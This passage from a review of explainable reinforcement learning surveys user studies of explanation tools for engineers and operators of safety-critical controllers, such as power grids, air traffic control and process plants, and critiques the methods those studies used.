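
They acknowledge that these tests have drawbacks. Predicting the next action is easy to score, because the right answer is whatever action the policy takes. But the aircraft has only three actions, so a random guess is right a third of the time. The explanation also can't mention the action that participants have to predict, which rules out some useful explanations. Testing goals requires several agents trained on different rewards, and researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal. In a counterfactual test, a counterfactual explanation can contain the answer.

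Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that gets no explanation, to show how well people do by guessing. They would keep participants' ratings as a supplement, because people's opinions affect whether they adopt a tool, and because being confident in a wrong answer can leave them worse off than having no explanation.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran the goal test with 100 online participants and agents that played Ms. Pacman. Ratings alone would have missed a large difference between two types of explanation. Participants gave them nearly the same average score for understanding (3.56 and 3.50 out of 5), but identified the agent's goal 53.0% of the time with one and 28.7% with the other, when guessing would give 25%.

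Prediction tests can also miss misunderstandings. Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to predict the output of a simulated classifier, which did not use RL, from highlighted stretches of a curve. Some predicted well but named the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier was using. An engineer with that misunderstanding might answer every test question correctly and then change the wrong part of the system. Asking people to state the rule as well as predict the output takes little extra effort and would reveal the misunderstanding.

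A test of single actions can also miss a problem that appears only across many actions. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) support objective user tests in *BXRL*, but argue that researchers should also explain recurring behaviour. They imagine a music service that plays the same song for 10% of requests. Each choice may be reasonable, and only the repetition needs explaining. Likewise, a regulator concerned about how often an aircraft passes close to the zone would learn little from a test about one turn.

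*XRL-Bench* (2024) uses "objective" in a different sense, for scores computed without people, such as faithfulness and stability. It warns that relying too much on human judgement can reward explanations for being persuasive. This warning applies mainly to ratings, because a persuasive but false explanation can raise a trust score but is much less likely to help people predict what the controller does. Computed scores are still necessary, because an unfaithful explanation might happen to help people predict correctly in the few situations a study covers.

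Recent studies often combine the two approaches. In the *ReShap* (2026) study, participants work out an agent's next action in Atari games from a readable policy, then rate their trust in agents on a five-point scale. The paper calls the rating task "trust calibration", but calibrated trust is trust that matches the agent's reliability, and ratings can show this only if researchers compare them with the agent's record.

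### Stand-ins for experts

Operators and certification staff are few and busy, so researchers often recruit other people. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 graduate students, after training and qualification tests, stood in for new nuclear plant operators. Other researchers find participants through online services where anyone can sign up.

Lay participants are acceptable when a study tests whether a chart is confusing, or whether people in general trust a fluent sentence too much. Researchers need experienced operators to find out what operators already know, which alarms they would check first, or what they would do with 10 seconds left to act.

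Kenny and colleagues compared experts and lay people directly by showing recordings from the track to nine drivers and engineers from the car's developer and to 30 online participants. The explanations improved the understanding of eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others, and the researchers found no difference in how the two groups changed their minds. That is encouraging, but with nine experts the study could have missed a sizeable difference. Lay results probably transfer less well to a chemical plant, because most adults know something about traffic but very few know anything about distillation columns.

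### Requests, needs and regulators

People can ask for an explanation that does not help them, and the Ms. Pacman ratings show that they may not notice. They can also fail to ask for one they need. In another of Kenny and colleagues' tests, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, so the driver had no obvious reason to ask why. The display showed that the planner was giving almost no weight to the cyclist. After seeing only this reading, the driver became more cautious. The researchers later found that the planner had no input for cyclists and that a separate emergency system had been braking. An interview about the car's visible behaviour would not have produced a request for what the display showed.

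Researchers should therefore treat a request for an explanation as a clue to what the person needs. They can ask in the interview what decision the explanation would support, and later compare the requested explanation with one designed for that decision.

Researchers often don't even have a request from regulators. Much of what they say about regulators' needs comes from standards, guidance and published plans, as in the Project Bluebird case study. Researchers sometimes infer operators' needs from documents too. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) draws its requirements for air traffic controllers and other operators from earlier literature. But other researchers have also interviewed and observed operators, which provides a check on those inferences.

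An authority's published rules are useful evidence because they set out what an applicant has to provide and carry more weight than one official's opinion. They reveal less about how an assessor reads the evidence, which parts the assessor finds unclear or what would change the decision. For example, a rule may require an "appropriate" explanation without defining "appropriate". Researchers could study these questions by giving assessors a realistic application for an RL controller, varying the explanations it contains, and asking the assessors to think aloud as they review it. If the application included a known fault, researchers could also measure which explanations helped the assessors find it.

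## What do engineers need to know?

Engineers can act on an explanation by changing the controller itself. They can rewrite the reward, collect more training data, retrain the network or add a fixed limit. The aircraft and its no-fly zone provide an example of each thing they might want to do first:

| What the engineer wants to do | A question about the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Find a fault | Why did it clip the zone on one flight in 500? |
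| Check the reward | Touching the edge of the grid costs 50, the same as 25 steps in the wrong direction. Does the agent ever fly into the edge to cut a bad flight short? |
| Compare versions | Two policies reach the target equally often. Do they rely on the same inputs? |
| Find the edge of reliable operation | How far can the zone move before the agent starts to enter it? |
| Prepare evidence for approval | Which tests and records support the claim that the aircraft keeps clear? |

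The needs that engineers have described to researchers mostly concern faults, rewards and limits. The other two purposes come mainly from frameworks and standards, such as Retzlaff and colleagues' project phases and the IEEE's draft standard.

### Ten practitioners and their tools

*Decisions that Explain Themselves* provides the most direct evidence, from 30-minute video interviews with 10 practitioners who often used explanation tools. Their work covered recommender systems, game AI, RL research, a wind farm and autonomous driving. The researchers asked why the practitioners used such tools, which ones they used, what they thought of them and how they would improve them. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately and then agreed on the themes.

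One of the practitioners' three goals was to detect abnormal behaviour. Engineers usually watch the agent and pick out decisions that look irrational, but one practitioner pointed out that an odd decision may be a mistake or a good move that the engineer doesn't understand. Knowing why the agent made the decision would help engineers tell which it is.

Another goal was to find a model's limits in order to improve it. One practitioner's self-driving vehicle kept hitting other cars in roundabouts. The explanations indicated that it was treating the roundabout as an intersection and finding no traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. Another practitioner added a saliency map, a picture that highlights the most influential inputs, to an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. The map showed that the agent was concentrating on useless background. The practitioner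 suspected a misleading reward and changed the algorithm, which solved the problem.

The third goal was to help end users trust the system to the right degree. If a vehicle keeps its speed while a pedestrian is crossing, the driver needs to know whether it has ruled out a collision or ignored the pedestrian.

The practitioners also had four kinds of complaint about their tools:

| The researchers' name for it | What practitioners saw | Typical tool |
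|---|---|---|
| Simplism | Explanations that repeated what the agent had just done, or were wrong when its behaviour was sophisticated | A simple surrogate, such as a decision tree |
| Parochialism | Good explanations in some situations and bad ones in others | A method with little training data or unrealistic assumptions |
| Subjectivism | Reasons that went beyond anything the policy could have worked out | A text generator trained on people's accounts of an agent's actions |
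| Formalism | Output that took too much effort to understand | A saliency map or a state-machine diagram |

Subjectivism is probably the most dangerous of these in safety-critical work, because it makes a controller look more capable than it is. One tool's explanation for a vehicle accelerating was that the next traffic light was about to turn green. The practitioner did not believe the policy could reason like that, and thought the road might have sloped downhill.

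The researchers list each practitioner under exactly one complaint, so each complaint rests on two or three people and may reflect the tool they happened to use. The sample also leaves out engineers who had tried explanation tools and given up. None of the three goals concerns getting a safety authority's approval, but game AI and recommender systems rarely need it.

### A tool built from the interviews

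The same researchers then built LangXRL, which replays an agent's behaviour with a one-sentence explanation of each step. To find the cause of a decision, the software hides one object at a time from the agent's input and measures how much its choice of action changes. To find the result, it hides the agent and measures how the other objects' behaviour changes. It then puts the strongest chain of influences into the template "I observed this, so I did that, to achieve this result." Users can also edit what the agent observed earlier and see whether it would have acted differently.

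The explanation "I brake to avoid the pedestrian" gives a purpose for braking, but the method establishes only that braking affected the pedestrian more than any other object. Some of the subjectivism that the practitioners complained about may therefore remain.

Seven RL developers and seven end users of their models tested LangXRL on simulated driving and StarCraft II battles. They compared it with an older method that learns from human-written examples and whose explanations they saw as plain text. In each task the researchers overrode the agents' decisions at 10 moments and asked the developers to report anything abnormal.

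With LangXRL, the developers found 87.1% of the planted decisions in the driving task, compared with 66.2% with the older method. With LangXRL they also reported 33 decisions that nobody had planted, 27 of which other practitioners agreed were abnormal. Replacing all the reported decisions raised the agents' success rate from 20.6% to 62.3%, a larger improvement than with the older method.

Each of the 14 participants then took control of one car among the RL-controlled ones. They reached their destination without a collision in 90.3% of runs after using LangXRL and 68.4% after using the older method. In StarCraft II, their teams won 65.2% of games after using LangXRL and 51.5% after using the older method. The abstract reports improvements of 25.1% and 16.9%, which don't follow from these figures.

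These results from a small test are encouraging, but LangXRL had an interactive display and the older method did not, so the explanations may not account for all of the difference. The researchers also don't say whether they varied the order in which people used the two methods, so practice may have affected the results.

The planted faults were also unusually easy for an explanation to expose. The researchers changed the action but not the policy, so the displayed reasons didn't match the action. One participant described spotting faults from such mismatches, as when the display highlighted a unit's low health but the unit attacked. By contrast, when a policy has learned the wrong thing, its faulty reasoning produces the action, so the explanation may look coherent.

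### Looking for later evidence

No later study appears to have repeated these interviews with engineers who build RL controllers. Two studies from neighbouring fields partly fill the gap.

RLExplorer is a tool that checks RL programs for faults during training. In *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024), people who tried it said that such faults are hard to find because they don't make the program fail openly. They valued the tool's warnings and its live plots of training signals. One said the plots were useful even when a warning was a false alarm. Engineers therefore want to understand what is happening during training, before they have a finished policy to explain.

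*XAgen* (2025) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at one multinational organisation about debugging workflows that combine several AI agents, rather than RL controllers. All 12 described a steep learning curve with existing interfaces and logs, which suggests that hard-to-read output is a wider problem than the complaint about formalism indicates.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a harder test than overriding single actions, which is to put the fault in the training code or the environment. For example, a temperature sensor in a simulated data centre might read 5°C too high, or a cooling agent trained on summer weather might have to work in winter. A discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 would make an agent settle for small near-term rewards.

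A developer, by default an AI coding agent, would then use an explanation method repeatedly while trying to repair the RL agent. The method's score would be the repaired agent's performance. In other runs, the developer would work without an explanation method, to show how much it could fix from the code and experiments alone. The August 2026 paper describes the design but reports no results, and Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that what helps a coding agent may not help a person. Still, repairing a controller is closer to an engineer's goal than answering a questionnaire correctly.

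There is some evidence that explanations can expose a fault of this deeper kind. In an experiment that Rachum and colleagues cite, Olson and colleagues (2021) hid the ship's position from an agent playing the video game Space Invaders. Counterfactual images raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%.

### Did the reward produce the intended behaviour?

Engineers write the reward, and if they get it wrong, a controller can learn perfectly and still do the wrong thing. *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2024) tested XRL-DINE, a dashboard that can help with this problem. The study concerns self-adaptive systems, which change their own set-up while running and use online RL to keep learning in operation.

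XRL-DINE uses reward decomposition. It trains a separate sub-agent on each part of the reward and adds up their Q-values to choose an action. Its dashboard shows which part most influenced a decision and where a sub-agent alone would have chosen a different action.

The test system was a simulated web application, which is not safety-critical. Its agent can add or remove servers and turn optional content up or down. The reward weights user satisfaction at 4, revenue at 2 and running costs at 1. In one sequence, requests increase and the agent turns the optional content down, giving up revenue to keep users satisfied and costs low. The revenue sub-agent keeps proposing another server.

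At one step the agent changes nothing, and the dashboard shows that adding a server was a close second. User satisfaction had the most influence, but the small contribution from running costs decided the choice. An engineer who would have preferred another server knows which weights to reconsider.

In Metzger and colleagues' 2023 preprint, 54 people used the dashboard to answer eight multiple-choice questions about 21 time steps. The questions covered why the system was in a certain state, why the agent preferred one decision to another, and which goals it was pursuing. Participants did not see the reward function. Metzger and colleagues describe the participants as software engineers, but 82% were students or researchers and only 11% worked in industry.

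Participants answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 21% expected from guessing. A third got all eight right. They did worst, at 72%, on why the agent had chosen one decision over another, which is what an engineer adjusting the weights would most need to know. Their ratings of the dashboard were positive 64% of the time for usefulness and 53% for ease of use. Almost a third had trouble learning to operate it.

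The preprint study did not include a group without the dashboard. Metzger and colleagues argued that people in such a group would have no realistic chance of answering, so the comparison would be unfair. The no-explanation group that Gyevnar and Towers recommend would test that assumption. An engineer with ordinary plots of the system's measurements and actions might do better than guess. The 2024 version makes the comparison, with 73 software engineers split into groups with and without the dashboard, but its abstract does not give either group's accuracy.

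The 76% result shows that people in the preprint study could read the dashboard. Debugging requires this, but nobody in the study had to find and correct a faulty reward.

### How close was the decision?

Counterfactuals can help engineers find the limits of reliable operation, because they show how much a situation would have to change before the agent chose a different action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) compared four ways of producing counterfactuals for a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations, where the agent decides how many bikes to move and between which stations. The researchers chose 100 situations in which the choice of action mattered most.

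All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the situations. One used a neural network to generate altered situations directly. After about 16 hours of training, it produced each one in less than a millisecond, but 18% of them broke basic rules, such as the rule that a station can't hold more bikes than its capacity. The other three methods searched through situations that the simulator could reach. Their counterfactuals broke none of the rules but took between 35 seconds and a little over three minutes each to find.

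An engineer at a desk can usually wait three minutes. An impossible situation could waste far more time, because the engineer might look for a fault that can never occur. But searching requires a simulator that can restart from any chosen moment, and the researchers had to add that ability to theirs.

Gajcin and colleagues also accepted any change of action as a counterfactual, whereas an engineer often has a particular alternative in mind, such as sending the bikes to station 4. They did not test whether the results help anyone, which they list as a limitation.

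### Inspecting a compressed-air controller

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, examined a controller much as an engineer might. It was designed for three 30-kilowatt compressors that supply about 5 cubic metres of storage at a tool factory. The controller receives the air pressure, a forecast of demand over the next few seconds and each compressor's current level, and it sets how hard the compressors work. The researchers trained it in a simulation based on factory measurements and evaluated it against recorded demand. On one representative day, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller and stayed within the 8-bar limit.

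They first tested how the policy responded to constructed states. At each of five pressures from 7.9 to 8.3 bar, they raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At lower pressures the output rose with demand, smoothly with one compressor and in jumps with three as more machines came on. Only one of the five pressures is below the 8-bar limit, so these tests cover the edge of the permitted range better than normal running.

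The researchers next measured sensitivities (how much a small change in each input alters the output) across 800 random states. Pressure mattered most in every set-up, and the compressors' current levels mattered little. The researchers then used SHAP, a feature-attribution method that divides an output among the inputs. SHAP mostly gave the same ranking, but in one set-up, unlike the sensitivities, it ranked a compressor's level above the demand forecast.

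Finally, Bezold and colleagues compared the attributions with the effects they expected from the physics. Low pressure should raise the output, high pressure should lower it, and a forecast of high demand should raise it in advance. The attributions matched these expectations in all nine combinations of low, medium and high pressure and demand. They concluded that the policy was physically plausible and operationally safe, but called for more research on rare conditions before anyone fully endorses such controllers for safety-critical use.

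They made all of these judgements themselves. They report no assessment by the factory's engineers or operators, or by anyone else outside the project.

An outside engineer might have started with the reward. The printed formula penalises energy use, pressure above a reference value and switching compressors too often. It does not penalise low pressure, so the best policy under it would be to leave the compressors off. The trained policy does not do that, so the formula is probably incomplete or misprinted. Comparing the attributions with physics would not reveal the discrepancy, because the policy's behaviour makes physical sense, so the engineer would also have to compare them with the reward.

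### When a plausible picture misleads

Bezold and colleagues also ran SHAP on a controller that had barely begun training. The most influential input was now the level of one compressor, ahead of pressure and forecast demand. They describe this input as "incorrectly identified" and conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well.

But the attribution may have been correct. A barely trained network could easily depend on the wrong input, and an engineer looking for faults would want to know that. Judging an explanation by whether it makes physical sense confuses whether the controller is good with whether the explanation faithfully describes the controller. An engineer who dismisses implausible attributions as errors will miss faults that the method could have revealed.

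Engineers who know a plant well can find a physical reason for almost any pattern, so they can also explain away a result that doesn't fit. When the fixed-speed compressor was off, its attribution tended to reduce the output, which the researchers found counterintuitive. They suggested that even the compressor's minimum output might exceed a low demand. This may well be right, and they advise caution, but they did not test it.

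A test by Towers and colleagues shows how readily people assume that an agent has a sensible goal. They trained each Ms. Pacman agent to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Lay participants who saw a saliency map picked the right goal only 22.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. They most often thought the agent trained to lose a life was trying to eat dots.

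Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right, either. When they saw a sentence describing the agent's next action, only 20.8% of the answers they felt very confident about were correct. Engineers would bring more knowledge to such a task, but also firmer expectations.

The Yokkaichi team's rule was to retrain any controller whose behaviour they could not easily explain. This rule has a similar weakness. It catches strange behaviour, but a controller that behaves sensibly for bad reasons can still pass. It could also lead the team to reject a good strategy that none of them had thought of.

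An explanation is more useful when it leads to a claim that engineers can check another way. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, applied SHAP to a simulated flight controller at high angles of attack and large sideslip angles, where an aircraft's response is strongly non-linear. The attributions indicated that the network had learned a nearly linear rule, with a slope that kept changing. Engineers can check this without SHAP by changing one input in small steps and seeing whether the command changes in proportion.

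Engineers can also write down what they expect before looking at an explanation, including which result would count against the controller. As a further check, they can plant a fault. If the compressed-air team shifted the pressure reading by a known amount and the attributions looked just as convincing as before, those attributions would not be evidence that the real sensor was sound.

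## What do operators need, and do explanations help them?

An operator on shift can only accept a controller's advice, override it or switch the controller off, whereas an engineer who distrusts the controller can retrain it. Operators usually know their plant, grid or airspace very well but little about machine learning. They have other duties while they decide, and they answer for the result.

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe these pressures in power grids, railways and air traffic, the three fields of a European research project called AI4REALNET. Railway dispatchers may have minutes to reschedule trains after an accident. Air traffic supervisors may decide how to divide up the airspace an hour or two ahead, or within minutes if a colleague falls ill. In power grids, every action has a last moment at which an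 operator can still choose it:

last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

For example, if a line will overload at 9:00 and a generator takes 90 minutes to start, the operator has to decide by 7:30 whether to start it. Rerouting power through other lines is much quicker, so the operator can decide on that later. If an explanation of the generator advice arrives at 7:35, it is too late to help with the decision, even if it is accurate.

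Most of the tools that researchers have shown to working operators are for forecasting or optimisation and do not use RL. Some, but not all, of the findings carry over to RL controllers.

### Fourteen operators and a hidden forecast

*Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) and *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) report the same evaluation in copper mining and paper making. Eight of the 14 participants were control-room operators who run flotation, the step that separates copper from ground ore. The other six run a digester, which cooks wood chips into pulp, and try to keep its kappa steady. Kappa measures how much lignin, which binds wood fibres, remains in the pulp.

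The researchers built a dashboard around a transformer, a type of neural network, that forecast copper recovery or kappa from the plant's sensor readings. The model took no actions. The dashboard showed the forecast, the accuracy of past forecasts, a matrix scoring each sensor's importance, and the sensor trends, marked at the moments that most influenced the forecast.

Operators first thought aloud as they explored the dashboard. Then, in a form of forward simulation, the researchers covered a new forecast with a sheet of paper and asked the operators to use the explanations to point to where the line would go. They assessed satisfaction through interviews and a five-point questionnaire. For safety reasons, the sessions took place on a separate system outside the control room.

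Only four operators used the importance scores and marks to work out the hidden forecast. (The paper's group sizes for this test don't match its list of participants, but four is a small number either way.) The others used their usual sensors to judge where the process was heading. An operator who does this can correctly predict an accurate forecast without understanding anything about the model. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend that such tests include a balance of right and wrong forecasts.

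All eight flotation operators struggled to find the information they needed. The researchers learned only after several follow-up questions that the dashboard left out sensors the operators normally consult.

### Why importance scores were not enough

The matrix worked badly as an explanation of the forecast, and most operators did not understand it at first glance, but it did lead them to look at the high-scoring sensors first.

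Operators with less knowledge of AI commonly assumed that an important sensor was a cause of the forecast change. Some could not see why kappa itself was important for forecasting kappa. Recent kappa values are obviously useful for predicting the next ones, but operators can't learn from them what is pushing kappa up or down. Operators also found it hard to see why a sensor got its score, even after browsing its readings. In the copper case, the matrix included inputs such as the day of the month, which operators don't use to run the process.

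Some operators also misread the accuracy display, taking its bands for the limits within which copper recovery or kappa should stay. Even after the researchers corrected this, operators generally did not use past accuracy to judge the current forecast.

Most participants also believed that the model adjusted the important variables by itself to improve results, and a few thought it was changing the process directly. Their plants already have automatic functions that calculate and deliver doses, so the assumption was reasonable. Zhang and colleagues warn that this assumption could make operators passive, or afraid to give feedback in case doing so harmed the process.

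They also suggest that an explanation built around the variables operators consider essential could help them judge a forecast, even if the model weighs those variables differently. Explaining a safety-critical controller this way would be a mistake, because operators would take their own reasoning for the model's. A display can show the operators' preferred sensors as plant data without presenting them as the model's reasons.

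Operators are likely to misread importance scores for an RL controller too, because it is easy to confuse the inputs that change the controller's command with the physical variables that change the plant. A high score for a temperature reading means that the command depends on that reading, not that temperature is causing the upset.

The software at Yokkaichi acted by itself only after the six-month trial, so an operator who believed it was doing so during the trial would have been wrong. A display for an RL controller therefore needs to show clearly which mode it is in. The hidden-forecast result applies less well to RL controllers. Operators have years of practice in predicting their plant but none in predicting a learned policy, so their usual methods may fail when the hidden item is the controller's next command.

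### A graph for asking "what if?"

Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, involved pulp-mill operators in designing a display for the same forecasting problem. They interviewed five operators, held workshops with six and tested the prototype with three others who had not taken part before. The operators wanted brief, direct exchanges with the software. They had little patience for rating its predictions, because that would help the AI without helping them run the process.

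They liked a forecast graph that updates when an operator drags in a planned action, such as a change to the cooking conditions, or an outside influence, such as wetter wood chips. One of the three testers said, "today we guess a lot", and saw the graph as a way to try things out first. Adjustments to the digester typically take hours to show an effect, so a bad guess can go unnoticed for most of a shift.

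The testers used a clickable mock-up, so the study shows that the idea appeals to operators but not that the new forecasts would be right. A model trained on past data could get them badly wrong. For example, if operators have usually added alkali when kappa was already climbing, the model may associate alkali with high kappa and forecast a rise after an addition that would lower it. RL offers a better basis for such a graph when engineers have trained the controller in a simulator, because the simulator calculates the effect of an action, although errors in the simulator would also make the forecasts wrong.

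*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project, which was also behind the copper and pulp dashboards, reports some results from later versions of them. Operators found it helpful to see how colleagues had handled similar situations, but old trends drawn over current data confused some of them. Some understood a band showing the forecast's uncertainty better than others did. The guidebook also notes that operators often don't distinguish between the AI model and the software that explains it. Their trust in a model could therefore depend on how convincing the explanation is rather than how good the model is.

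### Power grids and the time left to decide

Grid operators already explore "what if?" questions by hand. At RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, operators think of a possible action, try it in a simulator and judge the result, all while watching dozens of screens. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) proposes an assistant that would organise this work by task instead of by alarm. For each task, it would show the problem, the time left, the available actions and their expected effectiveness. In tense situations, it would interrupt less, give less information and be easier to dismiss. After an operator acted, it would report how the grid had developed, which operators now seldom learn in any detail.

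In an example from the proposal, forecasts at 7:00 show a possible incident in one area at about 9:00, with three corrective actions available. They also show a possible incident in a second area at about 8:30, with only one preventive action, which the operator can start only within the next few minutes. The operator needs to know how reliable the 8:30 forecast is and whether acting on it would weaken the first area. The operator could not learn either of these things from a list of the inputs that most influenced the AI's recommendation.

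RTE's assistant was a design that no operators tested for the paper. TenneT, the Dutch and German grid operator, has a tool in use called GridOptions, which searches for ways to relieve congestion over the next 24 hours and shows operators several options, with evidence for and against each. It uses optimisation, not RL. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested it with all eight senior operators who use it, in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*.

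All eight completed the 11 set steps, four of them without any help. Their trust in AI support averaged 69 out of 100, which the researchers call moderate. Three operators, two of whom the researchers had picked for their excellent results in the first session, also did some freer tasks. They then rated the tool's usability at 92 out of 100 and their workload at the bottom of the scale. Nobody used a version without the evidence for and against, so the study shows that operators can work with such a display but not that the evidence improves their choices.

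Koster and colleagues, who designed a more interactive version of this tool, concluded from their sessions with TenneT's operators that one style of support cannot cover all of their work. As the moment of action approaches, uncertainty falls but so does the time available:

| When | Uncertainty | What the operator and the software work out together |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | Low | One plan that restores safe operation, from a search the operator has limited to, say, one region and five minutes |
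| Same day | Medium | A set of staggered plans that balance cost and risk |
| Day ahead | High | Groups of plans for different weather forecasts |

The right answer to "why this plan?" can therefore depend on when an operator asks. In real time, the operator probably wants to know whether the plan clears the overload. A day ahead, the operator may want to know which weather forecast the plan depends on, and has time to compare it with others.

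Mussi and colleagues argue that simple explanations are often inadequate because the user has to take them on trust. They would rather let operators explore alternatives and find out for themselves where the AI is reliable. In their railway scenarios, what operators need depends on who makes the decisions. A dispatcher who makes decisions jointly with the AI would examine individual rescheduling options, whereas a supervisor of a highly automated system would review its performance and adjust its priorities.

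*AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of the AI4REALNET project, reports that by September 2025 the project had built RL agents for grids and railways and visual "what-if" tools for operators. It had also defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for measuring workload and trust. The summary reports no results from operators, so the case for exploration still relies on argument.

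### Agents that warn before they fail

No operator can check every decision of a controller that acts every five minutes. The controller could instead alert the operator when it is likely to fail. Marot, Donnot and colleagues organised a competition to test this idea, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2022). The competing agents ran a simulated grid for a week at a time, while an opponent program disconnected power lines at random moments. An agent could raise an alarm and identify one of three areas as the likely location of trouble.

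An agent that raised alarms constantly would never miss a failure, so the organisers gave each agent an "attention budget" to represent the operator's patience. The budget held at most 3 points. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points per day without alarms. A useful alarm had to come 10 to 60 minutes before the failure, ideally 35, to leave an operator time to study the problem.

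For an alarm raised t minutes before a failure, the published scores fit this formula:

score = 100 × [1 − ((t − 35) / 25)²] × F

F is 1 if the alarm was for the right area and 0.67 if it was not. (The formula in the paper lacks the square, but the scores don't fit without it.) An agent that failed without a useful alarm lost 200 points, and one that never failed earned 100.

The two best agents each failed in 8 of the 24 test weeks. The winner gave a useful warning before five of its failures, and the runner-up before four. Judging by the scores, only one of these nine warnings named the right area, while guessing would have got about three right. The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 in all, about 16 for each failure it usefully warned of. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then escaped, but an operator would still have had to respond to them.

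Both agents combined learned parts with rules and simulation, so they were not pure RL controllers. But a further experiment suggests that alarms work less well when the agent acts, a problem RL controllers are likely to share. The experiment used the same simple alarm rule with an agent that took no action and with one that took expert actions. The rule gave a successful warning in 14 of 24 monthly scenarios for the passive agent and 10 for the expert one. An improved rule, which simulated the loss of further lines, raised these figures to 21 and 13.

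The passive agent fails for obvious reasons, such as an overload that nobody corrects. The expert agent handles those problems, and its remaining failures are harder to foresee. Operators may therefore get the least reliable warnings from the most capable controllers, which they are also most likely to have stopped watching. The competition could not test this because it used an attention budget in place of a real operator.

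### A heat map for air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers often have less time than grid operators, and their displays are already full. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) tested a visual explanation with 21 people at a training school in Toulouse. Eleven were experts, mostly instructors, averaging 15 years' operational experience, and ten were students about to join a control centre.

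The software proposed course changes to keep aircraft apart. It used a genetic algorithm rather than RL, generating many candidate routes and repeatedly recombining the better ones. The plain display showed the proposed routes, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map also showed where the other candidate routes went, with green for areas where the aircraft stayed more than 7 nautical miles apart and red for areas where they did not. It let an air traffic controller see whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right, or how long a turn could wait.

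Every participant completed one practice scenario and one measured scenario with each of the two displays. A headset with eight electrodes recorded their brain activity, from which the researchers calculated two indices. The workload index was the ratio of two brain rhythms, which tends to rise with mental effort. The acceptance index was based on the difference in activity between the left and right sides of the forehead. Participants also answered questionnaires about their willingness to use the tool and how they expected it to affect their work.

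| Measure | With the heat map | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, from brain activity | Lower | 0.034 |
| Willingness to use the tool, rated | Higher | 0.048 |
| Acceptance, from brain activity | No significant difference | 0.070 |
| Expected effect on work performance, rated | No significant difference | 0.620 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the display had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant below 0.05. Running four tests makes a false positive more likely, and a common correction would lower the threshold to 0.0125, which neither of the two positive results would meet. The heat map also accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the workload index. None of these measures shows whether participants resolved conflicts faster or more safely.

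In interviews, experts ended up preferring the plain display, which was simple and resembled tools they already used. They worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Students were more open to both displays. The statistical analysis showed no difference in how the heat map affected experts and students, but with 21 people it could easily have missed one.

Participants thought the heat map would be more useful in training and planning, where time matters less. This fits the Spanish controllers' preference for minimal explanations in real time. It also suggests a tool could explain its reasoning fully in training and then show much less on shift, once controllers know what kind of advice to expect.

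### Explanation, advice or layout?

The simulated formaldehyde plant study is the clearest case here of people handling faults with a support system that used RL. In the journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the supported participants had a system that combined an RL agent with an influence diagram, a graph of causes, decisions and outcomes that experts had built from the plant's physics. Together, the agent and the diagram detected faults and recommended actions with specific values. The display also showed procedures that changed with the state of the plant.

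Abbas and colleagues report that support improved performance and reduced workload. In their abstract, they also report an increase in situation awareness, but in their introduction they warn of a possible decrease and of over-reliance. Both could be true. They used a self-rating scale and questions asked during the task, and people who follow good instructions may feel well informed while noticing less of what is happening elsewhere in the plant.

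A participant who recovered the plant faster may have benefited from earlier detection, the recommended value or not having to look up a procedure, rather than from any explanation. Abbas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which students stood in for nuclear plant operators, and a system that helped them identify the right procedure cut both errors and decision time by 25%. Help with procedures can evidently produce large gains, so researchers should not assume that explanations caused a faster recovery.

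To separate these effects, researchers could compare four versions of the display:

1. The existing display
2. The same information in the new layout
3. The new layout with recommendations
4. The new layout with recommendations and explanations

Only the difference between versions 3 and 4 would measure what the explanations add. The test would also have to include faults for which the recommendation is wrong.

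### Relying on advice

The main gap in the evidence from operators is how they respond to wrong recommendations. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test included no situation where the tool gave a less than ideal answer. Cartocci and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with the proposed solutions but did not report how often they accepted poor ones. These studies therefore can't show whether an explanation helps operators catch bad advice or makes that advice more convincing.

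Operators and designers expect over-reliance. In their plan for RTE, Marot and colleagues list it and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms. Persuasive recommendations could lead staff to stop working problems out for themselves and then lack the practice they need when the system fails. Participants in Toulouse had similar worries about vigilance and skills. Some of them, especially the students, began to doubt their own solution when the software proposed a different one.

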